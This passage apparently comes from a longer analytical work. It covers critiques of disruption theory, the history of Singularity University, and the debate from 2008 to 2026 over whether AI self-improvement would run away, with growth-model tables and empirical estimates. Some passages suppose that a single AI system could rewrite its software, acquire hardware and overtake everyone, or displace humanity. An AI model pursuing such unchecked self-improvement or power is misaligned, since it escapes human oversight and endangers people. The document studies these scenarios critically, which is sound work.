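Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard, attacked Christensen's theory of disruption in *The New Yorker* in June 2014. According to a summary in Slate (2014), she argued that his examples did not support it. US Steel, supposedly a victim of small, cheap mills, was still the country's largest steelmaker, and she thought labour problems explained more of its troubles. She also called the theory circular, because its supporters could explain any company's failure by saying it had failed to disrupt.

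Lepore's best-known counterexample was Seagate, a disk-drive maker that Christensen said had moved too slowly to 3.5-inch drives. Electronic Design's *Lepore challenges 'The Innovator's Dilemma,' Christensen responds* cites her figures showing that Seagate's sales doubled between 1989 and 1990, to $2.4 billion. Slate's writer objected that a few hand-picked counterexamples cannot disprove a theory any more than hand-picked examples can prove it. Michael Raynor, who had co-written a book with Christensen, replied in Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples* that researchers had kept questioning and improving the theory, while Lepore only wanted to discredit it.

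In 2015, Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh published a larger test, *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review. For each of the 77 examples in two of Christensen's books, they asked at least one expert what had happened. They did not mention disruption until the end of the interviews, so that the theory would not influence the experts' answers. They then checked each case for four elements of the theory.

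| Element of the theory | Cases with it | Cases without it |
|---|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 53 (69%) | 24 (31%) |
| Those products outran customers' needs, or were likely to | 17 (22%) | 60 (78%) |
| Established firms were able to respond | 47 (61%) | 30 (39%) |
| Established firms floundered as a result | 48 (62%) | 29 (38%) |
| All four | 7 (9%) | 70 (91%) |

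Christensen and Raynor had chosen these cases to illustrate the theory, so the sample should have favoured it. Overshoot, on which the mechanism depends, had the least support. One expert, asked whether surgery had outrun patients' needs before less invasive methods arrived, wondered whether that would mean "too little risk of death". The test relies on experts' opinions and sets a strict standard by requiring all four elements. But if the elements were unrelated and occurred at these rates, four or five cases would have all of them by chance. Seven did, which is not many more, so the results give little evidence that the elements occur together as the theory predicts.

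King and Baatartogtokh offered other explanations, including old pension costs, economies of scale and the larger number of start-ups. If 100 start-ups and five established firms each tried a new business model with a 2% chance of great success, the start-ups would average two successes and the established firms 0.1. Newcomers would then win most of the time even if every manager made sensible decisions.

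An expert whom King and Baatartogtokh consulted about Seagate thought each side was partly right. The company did overlook the 3.5-inch drive and lost its lead for a while, but it usually responded well to such threats. King and Baatartogtokh concluded that managers should treat disruption as a warning rather than a prediction. Christensen had predicted that makers of 2.5-inch drives would lose out to makers of 1.8-inch drives, but by 2015 nobody still made 1.8-inch drives.

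Christensen, Raynor and Rory McDonald published a defence in the *Harvard Business Review* in December 2015. *4 common misconceptions about disruption from Clay Christensen* (Feloni, 2015) reports their complaint that people used the word without having read a serious book or article on the subject. They argued that disruption is a process that can take years, that disrupters usually bring a new business model as well as a new product, that a disruptive company may still fail, and that an established firm should not dismantle a profitable business in a panic. They warned that the slogan "disrupt or be disrupted" could mislead managers.

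The point about failure answers critics who listed failed disrupters, but it also retreats from Christensen and Raynor's 2003 claim that disrupters with a foothold were on a path that would "ultimately crush the incumbents". Some evidence suggests that the more modest theory has predictive value. Christensen and colleagues describe a test in which business students tried to pick the survivors among new ventures at Intel, the chip maker. At first the students did no better than the overall survival rate of about 10%, but after a short lesson on the theory they improved by a statistically significant amount. The sample was small, and survival is a crude measure of disruption.

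By then, few people who used the word "disruption" meant Christensen's theory. Christensen and colleagues found disruption terms in 133 academic management articles published between 1993 and 2016, and in 66,773 articles for general readers. Newspapers and magazines publish far more articles than management journals do, so these counts overstate how much more common the terms were in popular writing. But the popular articles often used the word for any new threat, and marketers used it without requiring a cheap, inferior product or customers who already had more than they needed.

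### A school at a NASA research centre

Diamandis got the idea for Singularity University from Kurzweil's 2005 book, according to Scientific American's *Singularity University*. The founders also included Pete Worden, the director of NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley, and the school opened on the Ames campus. Digital Trends reported at the launch in February 2009 that Google had given $1 million. Later backers included Nokia, Autodesk and the biotechnology company Genentech.

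SpaceRef's *Singularity University Launches Inaugural Summer Program at Moffett Field* reports that the venture capital firm ePlanet Ventures gave the school $250,000, took a seat on its board, and sent a partner to lecture. The firm also agreed to mentor students on their business ideas, which would give it an early look at companies it might want to invest in.

The main course was to last nine weeks each summer and cost $25,000. From the beginning the founders also planned three-day and ten-day courses for executives, according to Slashdot's *NASA and Google To Back New "Singularity University"* (2009). The broadcaster KQED visited a $12,000 course on new technologies with about 80 students, including computer hackers, senior defence officials and executives from large companies. By 2013 a ten-day executive course cost $15,000, according to an archived version of Wikipedia's *Singularity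 University*. This was $1,500 a day, compared with roughly $400 a day for the summer course. The school was unaccredited, so its customers were paying for the teaching, the contacts and the name.

Singularity University's courses were more conventional than its name suggested. Discover's *At the New Singularity University, Ray Kurzweil Will Train Young Futurists* explained the name as a reference to machines surpassing the combined brains of the human race. In HuffPost's *Founding of the Singularity University* (2009), Diamandis said he wanted leaders who would understand "exponentially advancing technologies" and use them on "humanity's grand challenges". The Kurzweil Library's *Singularity University* adds the hope of stimulating "groundbreaking, disruptive thinking". Neither mission statement mentions superhuman intelligence, although artificial intelligence was one of the school's ten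 subjects.

Singularity University's students and graduates started companies, including Matternet, which set out to deliver goods by drone in places without good roads. But the school's finances increasingly depended on corporate customers. It began as a nonprofit and became a benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, in 2013. In 2018 it announced that it had raised $32 million from investors.

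In February 2018, a *Bloomberg Businessweek* investigation of Singularity University reported an allegation that a teacher had sexually harassed a student, allegations of discrimination, and a case in which an executive had aided a theft. Some faculty members were frustrated with the emphasis on profit, and Google had stopped giving the university $1.5 million a year.

The chief executive, Rob Nail, disputed parts of the article in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* (Nail, 2018). He wrote that many of the accusations concerned the earlier nonprofit and people who had since left, and that outside audits had found the company's employment practices compliant. He said Google had reduced its support for the summer course because the university had already decided to postpone and redesign it, and that Google was still funding another university project. He also attributed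 the loss of 14 jobs to that decision. Nail therefore confirmed the smaller grant, the job cuts and the absence of the summer course, but disputed the causes. He left in November 2019 as the company prepared further cuts, according to Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits*.

The allegations of misconduct are serious but unrelated to artificial intelligence. The move towards executives is more relevant because it shows which customers would pay for a Singularity brand and what they wanted from it.

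### The six Ds and the exponential organisation

Diamandis condensed his teaching into the "six Ds", which he and the journalist Steven Kotler presented in their book *Bold* (2015), using photography as one of their main examples. A product is *digitised* when it becomes information that a computer can store and copy, as photographs did. Progress is then *deceptive*, because the first doublings are too small to notice. Next the technology becomes *disruptive* and overtakes the old product. It is *demonetised* when people stop paying for what they used to buy, such as film, and *dematerialised* when it no longer needs a separate object, as when the camera became part of the phone. Finally, it is *democratised* when almost anyone can afford it.

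The argument depends mostly on the deceptive stage, when repeated doubling still produces small numbers. In 1975 an engineer at Kodak, the American film company that filed for bankruptcy in 2012, built a digital camera with a resolution of 0.01 megapixels. Seven doublings from there pass one megapixel, and only three more pass ten. A manager who judged the camera by its first few doublings would have dismissed it.

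However, a technology that will fail also shows little growth at first. A manager in the 1990s who saw poor sales of 1.8-inch drives could have decided that the drives were in the deceptive stage and invested heavily in a product that would vanish. The six Ds describe technologies that succeeded, and they provide no way to tell these from failures while the numbers are still small.

King and Baatartogtokh point out that Kodak's rival Fujifilm survived by using its knowledge of chemicals to move into coatings, cosmetics and other products, rather than by winning in digital cameras, which barely earned back their costs. Even in Kodak's industry, an executive who took the six Ds as an instruction to move into the new technology could have put the company's money into the least profitable business.

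Salim Ismail, the university's founding executive director, applied the same ideas to whole companies in *Exponential Organizations* (2014), written with Michael Malone and Yuri van Geest. They defined an exponential organisation as one with at least ten times the impact or output of its peers, thanks to new ways of organising that exploit accelerating technologies. Such a company has a grand purpose and some of ten further attributes. Five of these let it use outside resources, such as temporary staff, online communities and rented equipment. The other five are ways of running the company, such as constant experiments and self-managing teams. The book also includes a questionnaire that managers can use to score their own firms.

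The definition of an exponential organisation includes rapid growth, so a company that rents its equipment and experiments constantly but grows slowly does not qualify. To find out whether the attributes cause growth, a researcher would need to count the firms that had them and failed. Lepore's complaint about circular reasoning applies more strongly here than to Christensen, who described a mechanism that others could test case by case.

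### From thinking machines to management advice

The route from Good's ultraintelligent machine to Ismail's questionnaire has several steps, and each leaves something behind.

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion included neither a growth curve nor a product. Kurzweil added a curve of growth in computing. He used that growth as his main evidence and treated superhuman intelligence as one of its later consequences. People interested in the next ten years could then use the curve without considering superhuman intelligence.

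Singularity University then extended the curve from computing to a list of "exponentially advancing technologies" that also included biotechnology and robotics. Some had impressive records; the cost of reading a human genome, for example, fell very quickly for several years. But a long, measured trend in one technology is weak evidence of how another will progress.

Diamandis then claimed that any product follows the curve once it becomes digital. This works well for photographs, music and maps, which consist almost entirely of information, but less well for most other things. If computing makes up 10% of the cost of a hotel room and halves in price every year, after ten years the computing is almost free, but the room still costs 90% as much because the building, the cleaning and the land have not become cheaper. The hotel may still lose business to people who rent out spare rooms through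 a website, but more because of the new supply of rooms than because of the falling price of computing.

Finally, Ismail extended the argument from products to organisations. He argued that if technologies grow exponentially and companies plan for linear growth, companies must reorganise or be left behind. Nobody has measured a doubling time for an organisation's structure, so "exponential" now meant little more than "fast". Ismail also addressed a different audience, telling managers how to keep their companies in business, whereas Good had written about the survival of the human race.

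Falling costs alone do not explain why a rich company with good engineers can't adopt the new technology too. Christensen's theory of disruption offers a reason, but only where existing products exceed what customers need and newcomers start with something worse. Advice to executives repeated the theory's frightening conclusion, usually without those conditions. Uber and Airbnb, the website for renting rooms, served as examples of exponential organisations, although Christensen rejected Uber as an example of disruption.

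### Disruption and the Singularity compared

The table compares disruption, as consultants and speakers sold it, with the Singularity as Vinge and Kurzweil described it.

| Feature | Disruption in marketing | The Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitability | Newcomers will overtake every industry | Vinge thought nobody could prevent it if it was possible; Kurzweil treated it as certain |
| Urgency | A firm must act now, before the change is visible | Vinge expected it by 2030, Kurzweil in 2045 |
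| Obsolete incumbents | Established companies | Unaided human minds |
| A guide for sale | Books, courses and consultants | Kurzweil's books and health advice; Vinge offered none |
| Causal loop | None: the new product does not design its successor | Machines design better machines |
| Claim about minds | None | Machines surpass human intelligence |
| Worst outcome | A company closes | Human extinction |

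The similarities are strongest where someone is selling something. Inevitability and urgency help to sell almost any kind of preparation, from insurance to bomb shelters. The Singularity is hard to sell this way, because an executive with results due this quarter has little reason to spend $15,000 preparing for 2045. Disruption supplied a nearer deadline, which may help explain why a school named after the Singularity taught it. Christensen's own theory is less urgent. In his account, Netflix began by posting DVDs to a few groups of patient customers and took years to win over most customers of Blockbuster, the leading video rental chain.

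Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, objects most to the claim that general AI is inevitable. Davis argues that when companies and futurists present AI as an evolutionary force beyond anyone's control, they hide the fact that particular people are building it for profit and power. In Davis's view, optimists and pessimists both make this mistake. This is a fair criticism of Kurzweil, whose predicted merger of people and machines is the version of the Singularity Davis discusses. Davis does accept that general AI is possible, which is a separate question from whether it is inevitable.

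The differences matter more for judging whether the Singularity will happen. Seagate disrupted the industry with its 5.25-inch drive, then was slow to adopt the 3.5-inch one. Disruption can therefore happen repeatedly in one industry without speeding up, since a smaller drive does not make its maker better at inventing the next. Good's machines, by contrast, would get better at designing their successors. Studying companies that lost their markets could not settle whether that would cause an intelligence explosion.

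The stakes are also different. When a company loses to a disrupter, its customers usually get something cheaper, its staff can look for other jobs, and its investors may own shares in the winner. If machines displaced humanity in the way Vinge feared, there might be nobody left to benefit. Advice to experiment quickly and accept failure can therefore suit a company, but it should not be applied when human survival is at risk.

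Singularity University is strong evidence for part of the repackaging claim. It used the vocabulary of the Singularity to sell management courses, and raised money from investors to sell more. The history doesn't support the further idea that the Singularity began as a grander name for disruption. Good published his argument 32 years before *The Innovator's Dilemma*, and the university borrowed the Singularity's name for business training.

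The university's product also did not depend on Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. An executive could accept either Ismail's advice or Good's argument and reject the other. The premise about returns that Good left out appears in neither the six Ds nor Ismail's ten attributes. The university's troubles were therefore not evidence against an intelligence explosion, and strong enrollment would not have been evidence for one.

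## Would self-improvement run away? The debate from 2008 to 2026

Good never explained why each machine's gain in ability should outweigh the growing difficulty of the next improvement. In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had already argued over Yudkowsky's 1996 series, returned to the subject in a long exchange of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* describes their main disagreement as whether generally intelligent AI systems could improve themselves very quickly, a process they nicknamed "foom". Others later put the question into equations and looked for data to test them.

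### Returns on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called the central quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment. A machine uses its abilities to get more processors, faster processors or better algorithms, which make it more capable. The question is whether each round of improvement is large enough to sustain the next.

He compared this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Whether the reaction grew depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. With k below 1, the reaction dies away. Fermi's team pulled out a control rod until k reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

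The reaction grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had alone given a k of 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. The same return per round can therefore produce slow or explosive growth, depending on how long each round takes.

In Yudkowsky's sketch, AI self-improvement dies out if k is below 1. In many search problems, steady gains take exponentially more work, so a machine that does w units of work might get back only log(w). Starting from 1,000 units, it gets back about 6.908. If it adds those to the original 1,000 and tries again, it gets back about 6.915, and further rounds change almost nothing.

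If k is slightly above 1, machines gradually take over the economy's thinking and growth speeds up. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it. Hanson himself forecast that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. If k is well above 1, a single system could rewrite its software, acquire more hardware and overtake everyone else before anyone had built a new chip factory.

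Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion, and his main evidence was human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so larger gains in intelligence had not needed exponentially more natural selection. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas a machine could use its discoveries to improve its own hardware and software.

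The evolutionary record is evidence against the view that intelligence always becomes exponentially harder to improve. But engineers work differently from natural selection, and Yudkowsky himself wrote that nobody should expect the same steps to be hard for both. His argument makes large returns conceivable but doesn't show how large they are.

### One project or the whole economy

Hanson thought improvements would come from many companies and spread among them, as knowledge spreads among nations. Even if knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, the most advanced country need not pull further and further ahead, because others can learn from it. Yudkowsky noted that China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3%. China could easily import what others had already learned. Human ancestors, by contrast, did pull away from chimpanzees, because chimpanzees could not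 acquire their genes.

An AI project resembles a country more than a species if its advances spread easily to rivals. Yudkowsky pointed out that AI systems differed so much that one could rarely use another's improvements, and that the leaders might keep their methods secret. He also thought that if the returns to self-improvement were large enough, such sharing wouldn't matter, because even a week's lead could become unbeatable. Hanson expected successful designs to become more alike and developers to trade more improvements. Yudkowsky partly conceded this point, because chess programs had improved faster once their makers began to share code.

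Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose laboratory built computer tools in the 1960s partly to help its staff build better tools. The laboratory became famous but never pulled far ahead of the rest of the industry. Yudkowsky replied in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" that the tools left the researchers' own brains unchanged. If better tools double the speed of a tenth of a person's work, the whole job takes only 5% less time, so the self-improvement loop stays weak until machines do nearly all the work.

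Since 2008, several companies have built leading AI systems by similar methods and quickly adopted one another's advances, which fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky has also conceded that neural networks improved earlier and faster than he had argued in the debate. But people did most of the research in those years, so the period does not show what happens when machines do it.

Hanson's argument is more about who gets ahead than whether growth runs away. A thousand companies that share every improvement could achieve runaway growth together even if none could alone. This sharing might matter less to people than it seems, because they could still fall behind. Yudkowsky noted that new algorithms would not transfer to human brains.

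### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument in a form that made its weakest point easy to find. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers (2010) distinguished AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average person, from AI+, which is more intelligent than anyone, and AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

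1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each step assumes that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention intervenes. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, far more cautious timescales than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

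To support the step from AI to AI+, he argued that people would probably build AI by a method they could keep improving. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer has the same drawback, because a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original. Programs and learning algorithms usually do have room for improvement.

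The step to AI++ depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if each gain is half the previous one, as in the earlier illustration of Good's argument, intelligence never passes a fixed limit.

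Chalmers considered such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. He answered that small differences in ability among people lead to large differences in what they design. For example, Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person invents nothing important. This example is weaker than it seems, because Turing drew on earlier mathematics and other people's engineering, and a comparison between two people is little evidence of whether progress would be as easy for the tenth generation of machines as for the first.

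He also showed that the argument needs only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others people care about. The argument does not depend on intelligence being a single thing. Programming ability might grow explosively while wisdom or scientific judgement improved only a little, so the link needs its own evidence.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) answered 26 contributions to a symposium on his earlier paper. He was mildly disappointed that none of them had focused on the proportionality thesis.

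### From Bostrom's ratio to a growth model

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom wrote the rate of improvement as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. If a machine supplies most of the effort and recalcitrance stays the same, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises as fast as intelligence does, growth is only linear.

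The ratio separates two things that Good had treated as one, but we can't forecast AI progress with it alone, because we can calculate a recalcitrance afterwards to fit any speed of improvement. A forecast also needs an independent estimate of how the difficulty of further improvement changes as the system improves.

Economists already had a way to make such estimates. A model that Charles Jones developed in 1995 to explain economic growth gives, in a simplified form:

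dA/dt = A^φ L^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets from a given amount of computing power, and L is research effort. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 1, twice the effort yields twice the progress, and if it is ½, doubling progress takes four times the effort. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects further progress. It is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier and negative if the easy discoveries run out.

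Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A, and dA/dt becomes proportional to A^(φ+λ). Growth runs away if φ + λ is greater than 1. When φ is below 1, this is the same as saying that r = λ/(1−φ) is greater than 1. The number r gives the returns to research, roughly how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. (Sandberg's single exponent, described earlier, corresponds to φ + λ here.)

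The table takes λ as 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Returns to research | Change in each doubling time | Tenth doubling takes | First ten doublings take | All later doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.25 | 13% shorter | 3.4 months | 70 months | Finish after about 93 months |
| r = 1 | None | 12 months | 120 months | Never finish |
| r = 0.8 | 19% longer | 57 months | 295 months | Never finish |

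With r at 1.25, φ is 0.2 and each doubling takes 2^−0.2, or about 0.87, times as long as the one before. With r at 0.8, φ is −0.25 and each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long. If φ stays at 0.2 but duplication of effort lowers λ from 1 to ½, r drops from 1.25 to about 0.63 and growth slows down instead of speeding up.

The first 12 months are also an assumption, and they matter as much as r over the first few years. If enough AI researchers were added to raise total effort eightfold at once, every time in the table would shrink by a factor of eight. Even with r at 0.8, software would then become about a thousand times as efficient in a little over three years. Sudden change is therefore a reason for concern whether r is above or below the threshold. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* similarly points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, without any further acceleration,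 each year would bring a decade's progress.

### What the data say about returns

Critics of the intelligence explosion often cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured how much research it took to keep several industries improving. By the 2010s, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

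But the same figures favour an explosion when put into the growth model. Transistor numbers doubled about 21 times over those four decades, so each doubling took only about 14% more work than the last. If machines had been doing the research, and each doubling of transistor numbers had doubled their speed, the extra speed would have far outweighed the extra work. The chip industry's r is about 5. For the American economy as a whole, the paper's figures imply an r of only about a third.

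The evidence shows that research gets harder, but not that it gets harder fast enough to stop runaway self-improvement. Recent work has focused on software, which a company can improve on the chips it already owns, without waiting for new factories.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the best-known case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. They estimated r, the returns to software research, from past progress in AI and concluded that it could well be above 1. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Houlden also accounted for the size of the initial jump in research effort and the distance to the limits of software. They used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They put the probability of fitting more than three years of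 AI progress into less than one year at about 60%, and the probability of fitting in more than ten years at about 20%.

That range for r includes both slowing progress and runaway growth. If λ is again 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes nearly three years with r at 0.4. With r at 3.6, the formula reaches infinity after about 30 months. The probabilities therefore mostly reflect how Davidson and Houlden weighted the values within the range. The two Forethought papers also don't independently confirm each other, because both draw heavily on one set of estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues.

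*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* examines the estimates for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. The ranges fall on both sides of 1, and the measures of research input and output are poor. AI companies hired more researchers and bought more chips in the same years, so an analyst who credits all the progress to the researchers will overestimate what extra researchers could achieve alone. The title's call for experiments is sensible. A company could give similar teams different amounts of computing power and compare what they produce.

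### Whether computing power holds researchers back

An AI company might soon have a million artificial researchers but only enough chips to test a few of their ideas. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Suppose the two inputs start out equally important, and the number of researchers rises a thousandfold while computing power for experiments stays fixed. The standard formula then gives these results.

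| Elasticity of substitution | Research output rises by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (no change) |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 2.58 | About 330 |

If the elasticity is below 1, adding researchers cannot raise output beyond a certain limit. A software explosion would then stall, no matter how high r had seemed while chips were plentiful.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity from 2014 to 2024 data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their basic model gave 2.58, which would be easily high enough to allow an explosion. A second version, which assumed that important experiments must be about as large as the leading models of the day, gave about zero.

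The data could not settle which version is right. They covered only four companies over eleven years, and none of those companies had research teams made up mostly of machines. The result depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. If they can, better software lets them run many more tests on the same chips. If ideas that work on small models often fail on large ones, researchers need a large, expensive experiment each time.

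### Thinkism and the time experiments take

Kevin Kelly had raised a broader form of this objection in his 2008 essay "Thinkism", his word for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone. He argued that a superhuman mind that had read every medical paper would still not know how to cure ageing, because much of the necessary evidence doesn't exist yet. Getting it requires experiments, which can run only as fast as cells and patients respond.

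Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, used a simulation to make a similar argument against Bostrom's "fast takeoff", which would last minutes, hours or days. A simulated researcher tests ideas one at a time from a pool in which only some are useful. A perfectly intelligent researcher always picks the best idea available, while a mediocre one does so a tenth of the time and otherwise picks at random. Even when good ideas are extremely rare, the perfect researcher is at most ten times as fast, because it can do no better than choose correctly every time.

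The length of each test mattered much more. When each test took 100 times as long, as it might in a physical laboratory, the perfect researcher needed 902 units of time to finish instead of 9.4.

Luuk found a limit on the value of intelligence because intelligence in the simulation affects only the choice of idea. A real scientist can also invent a quicker test, run several tests at once, or find a theory that makes most tests unnecessary. The finding about delays is more robust, since even choosing the perfect experiment does not make it shorter.

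Kelly's objection is strong against Kurzweil's promises about medicine and nanotechnology, and against Yudkowsky's scenario of a machine that designs molecular factories by email. It is weaker against improvements in software, where experiments run on computers. Luuk accepts that purely digital work loosens the limit. The limit doesn't disappear, though, because training a large model can still take months.

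### Chollet, Thorstad and the choice of scale

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in "The implausibility of intelligence explosion" (2017) that self-improving systems already exist. One is science, which produces tools and knowledge that scientists use to do more science. In his view, it advances at a roughly steady pace even though the number of scientists and the money they spend have grown exponentially. He expected AI to meet the same bottlenecks. Like Cegłowski, he doubted that a brilliant mind could achieve much alone.

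The comparison with science is the more useful part of his case because it is a claim about returns, but it depends on how scientific progress is measured. Science may well be advancing steadily if measured by major discoveries, but it has advanced exponentially if measured by transistors on a chip, and there is no agreed measure that covers both.

The philosopher David Thorstad made the most systematic set of objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He took the hypothesis to be that recursive self-improvement will make the general intelligence of artificial agents grow at an accelerating rate, causing a break in human history. He thought advocates needed strong evidence for this claim because sustained acceleration is rare. He argued that ideas become harder to find, that the slowest part of the work will eventually limit overall progress, and that physical resources are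 finite. He added that exponential growth in computing power has usually brought only linear gains in performance, as in computer chess.

He is right that the burden of proof lies with the people who predict an explosion, and that Good, Vinge and Chalmers did not meet it. His chess example is less convincing. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as much as the opponent. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly, but the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's grows exponentially. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that both descriptions are correct, since Elo is a logarithm of a more basic measure of strength.

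Neither scale measures how much better a chess program, or an AI system, has become at research. The choice of scale can even make a finite improvement look infinite. If a system goes from one mistake in a hundred tasks to one in a thousand, then to none, its average run of tasks between mistakes rises from 100 to infinity, while its accuracy rises only from 99% to 100%.

The growth model avoids some of these problems because it measures efficiency, but it describes something narrower than Good's explosion. If r is above 1, a company gets more and more artificial researchers from the same chips, each about as able as a person. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this a labour explosion. He treats it as a lower bound because those researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. That is a reasonable expectation, but the estimates of r do not measure gains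 in intelligence.

### How long each generation takes

The growth model also assumes that every improvement immediately helps produce the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, replaces that assumption with a generation time, the wait before each new system is ready.

Suppose a system's ability A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² a month. If the system improves continuously, A reaches infinity after one month. If it instead improves in monthly steps, adding A² each time, A goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, but it is still finite after any number of months.

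Ord proves that a mathematical singularity requires ability to keep rising past every limit and generation times to shrink fast enough. Doing very well on one condition does not make up for failing the other. In his example, a system that multiplies its ability by 2^A in each generation, with generation times of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, has no singularity, while a system that adds only 1/n in its nth generation does have one, because its generation times shrink slightly faster.

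The example also shows why the mathematical question can distract from the practical one. If the fast improver starts at 1 and its first generation takes a month, its ability is a number with 620 digits after little more than two months, even though the curve has no singularity. People living through that would care more about how far the process goes before something stops it.

Ord thinks generation time probably has a lower limit. The loops that could improve AI range from seconds, for the software that directs a model's work, to months for training and decades for a new way of making chips. The shortest loops affect only a small part of a system, and on their own they would soon run out of improvements. He therefore considers it plausible that growth would go through several phases. Human researchers first keep AI improving exponentially. As machines take over the research, generations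 get shorter and growth speeds up. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, then levels off near some ceiling.

The level of that ceiling matters a great deal, but it cannot be inferred from r. Current kinds of chips or neural networks might reach their limits well before any machine reached the limits of intelligence. In that case, an explosion could happen and still end with systems much less powerful than those Kurzweil describes.

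Ord's results also weaken the evidence on both sides. The condition for a singularity depends on the whole future path of returns, so a measurement over a few years cannot show whether it is met. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% after that would look like the start of a singularity, but if the pattern continued, the quantity would still be finite at every date. An r of 1.2 today could fall below 1 as the easier improvements run out, or rise if AI researchers found a better approach. Ord still counts a value above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and a value below 1 as some evidence against.

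### Numbers that could settle it

Most of these disagreements are about quantities that researchers could in principle measure: the value of r, the elasticity between researchers and computing power, the length of a generation, and the time it takes one company's advance to reach its rivals. The case for an explosion would be seriously weakened if careful experiments put r near 0.5 in every branch of AI. Thorstad's argument against one would be weakened if they put r near 3 and small models were good enough for most tests.

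Marketing claims can seldom be tested this way. Diamandis's six Ds offered no such test, and a promise that AI will transform every industry has no threshold like r = 1. A company that says its systems are improving themselves could supply numbers to test that claim. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report how long their generations take, especially for the main stages of training. Outsiders would then have a specific reason to doubt a company that claimed runaway progress while its generation times stayed the same.

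## Superintelligence as a company goal and the critics of hype, 2021 to 2025

Until about 2020, most people who promoted the Singularity wrote books, argued on mailing lists or taught short courses. Over the next five years, companies with billions of dollars to spend made it their stated goal to build superintelligence, a machine that far surpasses the best humans at all intellectual work. Critics of technology hype answered with several arguments, some of which are about the people making the promises and would hold whether or not such a machine is possible.

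### From a tax proposal to a superintelligence laboratory

In March 2021, Altman (2021) published "Moore's Law for Everything", an essay about how OpenAI's work would affect wages and wealth. He wrote that smart machines would help people make smarter ones in "a recursive loop of innovation", and that the revolution was "unstoppable". This is Good's feedback loop, except that people still take part in it. Altman mentioned neither Good nor the Singularity, and most of the essay is about tax.

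Altman expected AI to push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero, so that wealth would go to the owners of companies and land. He therefore proposed that the United States tax both at 2.5% of their value each year and share the proceeds among all adults. His estimate starts with companies worth $50 trillion and land worth $30 trillion. It assumes that their combined value doubles to $160 trillion in ten years and that the tax lowers this by 15%, to $136 trillion. A 2.5% tax on that raises $3.4 trillion a year, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults, close to the $13,500 he gave.

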